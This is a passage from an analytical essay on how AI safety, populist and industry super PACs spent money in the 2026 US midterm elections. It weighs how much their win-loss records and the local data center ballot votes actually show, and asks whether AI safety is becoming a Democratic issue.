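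The employees' donations are some of the better evidence that industry researchers can tolerate criticism of corporate power, because they gave to a committee that wants to make their industry's political money toxic. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, also reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. The donors Curi interviewed were mostly afraid that industry spending would silence candidates. People can object to companies' influence over politics in this way without objecting to profit or private ownership.

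Anthropic's role makes it harder to describe the contest as industry against safety. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic with OpenAI among the companies and investors that gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups. A populist who also saw Anthropic as part of the industry could attack Public First's candidates as readily as Leading the Future's. In the general election, the populist committees targeted none of the candidates Gage lists for Public First, so the two wings at least avoided spending against each other's choices.

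### What the money bought

According to Gage's guide, the safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million and the industry committees spent $27.9 million, based on federal records as of November 6. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker with a total of $79 million, compared with Gage's $72.3 million. The committees' post-election reports were due on December 3 and may change both totals.

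The $44.4 million includes spending on both strategies. Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million and Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million, so the populists probably spent no more than about $18 million. Public First and its allies would then have spent at least $26 million.

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the Public First and Leading the Future networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million in a single primary to support or oppose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Neither network fully got the result it wanted, because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

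The primary also distorts the party balance of Public First's spending. Counting money that passed through Public First PAC, the Democratic arm received about $19.4 million and the Republican arm $8.2 million. But if the roughly $15 million for Bores all came from the Democratic arm, only about $4.4 million was left for other Democrats, and Public First may have spent more on Republicans than on Democrats outside that race.

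The general-election results were as follows.

| Network | Whom it supported or attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | All four won |
| Public First, Republicans | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer, Pete Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
| Tomorrow Together | Attacked Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan | All six lost |
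| Guardrails Alliance | Attacked Husted, Aaron Flint, Jay Feely, Laurie Buckhout, Jimmy Gomez | All five lost |
| Leading the Future, main competitive races | Supported Darline Graham, Flint, Buckhout | All three lost |

The populists' record of 11 out of 11 covers ten people, because both committees attacked Husted. Flint and Buckhout also appear twice in the table, each as a victory for Guardrails Alliance and a defeat for Leading the Future. The results therefore provide less independent evidence than the totals suggest.

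The industry group Leading the Future had one notable success. It supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, who beat Singer, the Republican supported by the safety network's Public First. The result still followed the national pattern, in which Democrats did well whoever supported them.

### Ten targets in a Democratic year

The populists attacked ten people, nine of them Republicans, in an election in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The committees also chose their targets selectively. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) described Tomorrow Together's four House targets as vulnerable before the election. Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026) reported that the alliance looked for industry-backed candidates in competitive districts.

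If each of the nine Republicans had an 80% chance of losing regardless of the populists' spending, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). At 90% each, the figure is 39%. The real chance of nine defeats would be higher because a national swing moves the races in the same direction. Unless some of the nine were otherwise expected to win, their defeats are weak evidence that the spending worked.

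Marshall's defeat is the most plausible such case. It gave Democrats their first Senate victory in Kansas since 1932. But Tomorrow Together entered Senate races less than two weeks before the election, when it announced $2.5 million in advertisements against Marshall and Husted (Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Republicans also lost Senate races in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, where neither populist committee targeted a candidate.

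In Ohio, Husted lost to the Democrat Sherrod Brown. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate. His win despite that spending should encourage anyone who wants to run against a rich industry, but it is much harder to credit his win to a committee that spent at most $2.5 million there in the last days of the campaign.

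Gomez is the only target whose defeat can't be explained by a swing to the Democrats, because he was a sitting Democrat in Los Angeles and lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, written by two campaigners, presents the race as a rejection of a "pro-tech" Democrat. That may be right, but Gonzales-Torres disagreed with Gomez about much besides AI. At most, the race shows that attacking industry money can work among left-leaning voters, and it provides no evidence about conservatives.

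Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers broader evidence with a similar weakness. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were boosters. It doesn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who survived. If 174 of 200 House Republicans had been boosters, a random 15 would include about 13 boosters, so the same result could occur even if AI had no effect on how people voted.

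### What a fair comparison would need

A committee can improve its win-loss record by choosing easy races. White gives the example of the main cryptocurrency super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A committee that attacks candidates can do the same by targeting those who are already likely to lose.

Vote margins would be more informative. An analyst could use the district's past votes and the swing in similar districts to estimate each candidate's expected margin, then compare it with the actual margin. The following figures are invented.

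| Committee's action | Expected result | Actual result | Apparent effect | Win-loss record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a Republican | Loses by 6 points | Loses by 7 points | 1 point | Success |
| Supports a Republican | Loses by 6 points | Loses by 2 points | 4 points | Failure |
| Supports a Democrat | Wins by 5 points | Wins by 5 points | None | Success |

The most effective spending in the table counts as a failure. The Republicans Public First backed lost, but they may still have done better than they would have without its support. Ricketts's victory in Nebraska is no easier to interpret, because the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million opposing his opponent.

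Finding similar races without populist messages would be difficult, because voters in districts that the populist committees ignored could easily have heard much the same argument from somebody else. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Newsweek says Democratic campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, more than 20 times what Tomorrow Together spent in total.

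The comparison would also have to account for what Public First told voters. Koltai's investigation covered more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both Public First and Leading the Future adapted their advertisements to each party's voters. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees ran both pro-Trump and anti-Trump advertisements. None of the examples mentioned AI. If much of Public First's advertising was like this, voters may not have heard any warning about catastrophic risk in neutral language, so the defeats of the Republicans it backed are not evidence against giving conservatives such warnings.

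A committee could run a much better test itself. It could pick 20 of 40 similar races at random, then run advertisements about corporate power in ten and about technical safety in the other ten. The remaining 20 would get neither, for comparison. Campaigns dislike giving up control over where they spend, but even mailing leaflets to randomly chosen neighborhoods would separate the message's effect from the national swing.

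After the election, lawmakers who saw colleagues lose may become more willing to regulate AI, as the populists hope, or they may decide that safety groups are part of the opposing party. Shaunna Thomas, who directs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the test was whether candidates who took industry money and opposed real regulation lost, and whether people clearly understood this as a central reason. The candidates lost, but a surviving Republican could reasonably blame their defeat on Trump's unpopularity or the price of electricity.

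### Electricity bills and the data center votes

Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. The measures were in ten states according to Gage and nine according to Semafor, and almost 20 were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies that wanted tax breaks.

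These votes are in some ways better evidence than the congressional races. A ballot measure has no party label, so a Republican could vote against a data center without helping a Democrat. The results fit the dial tests and the Humans First campaign, in which conservatives were willing to act against technology companies.

But a resident may oppose a data center because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills. Make the Road Action, the group behind the article in In These Times, reports that more than 77% of the voters it surveyed in northeastern Pennsylvania were worried about data centers, especially about the effect on their bills. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek, "This election was about costs and corruption." Brown's advertisement against Husted combined the two, accusing him of giving $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". That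 complaint is about corporate power and is unrelated to losing control of an AI system.

The places that voted weren't typical either. Some measures were responses to particular projects, and a town is more likely to hold a vote if many residents are already angry. Researchers could compare these votes with votes on other large users of power and water, such as factories. If factories did just as badly, hostility to AI would explain little of the result.

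An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Treating that figure as a measure of fear about AI would also exaggerate the fear. The question combined the two subjects, so the 56% includes people worried about extinction, people worried about a $40 increase in their electricity bill, and people who wanted more data centers. In These Times attributes the same percentage to a Wall Street Journal poll and describes it as being about data centers alone.

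### Whether AI safety now belongs to the Democrats

The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so it has not yet voted on AI. Statements and plans since the election suggest a closer connection with the Democrats, but only some come from the AI Safety faction.

At a Democratic conference in Denver on November 13, Tomorrow Together announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI (ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026)). Flaherty said the issue had been "a jump ball" at the start of the campaign, but that Democrats now had the lead because of Trump. Ganapathy said of the Republicans, "I'd rather be us than them." Both expect to use the issue to win elections, and a bipartisan law would give them less to campaign on.

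Public First has not publicly given up on Republicans. Its leader, Brad Carson, told Politico, "We showed our might," which leaves open how the group will divide its money between the parties next time. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and also intends to keep spending, saying that "2028 will show who actually cares". If both networks keep funding candidates in both parties, their money alone won't make AI policy a partisan issue. But Public First's winners so far are four Democrats and one Republican, which could make it harder to recruit Republican donors and candidates.

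Trump's allies attacked Anthropic and safety advocates in September, before anyone knew the results. ABC News reports that some other Republicans have distanced themselves from Trump's support for the industry, notably Ron DeSantis, who may run for president. The Democratic data analyst David Shor told the Denver conference that voters of both parties embrace AI regulation. Voters can come to trust Democrats more than Republicans on AI without Republican voters turning against regulation, and so far that seems closer to what has happened.

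The climate precedent suggests that the parties could split as leading Democrats take up the issue, and data centers make that more likely. Newsweek found that the two parties in Congress were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on its five-point scale and Democrats 1.97. A campaign that treats data centers and catastrophic risk as one issue could spread that division to subjects on which the parties still largely agree.

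Even after the Republican defeats, most bills still need Republican votes. They need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future pointed out during the campaign. With seven gains and no losses, Democrats and their allies would have 54, so they would need six Republicans. Ricketts is the only Republican senator among the winners Gage lists for Public First.
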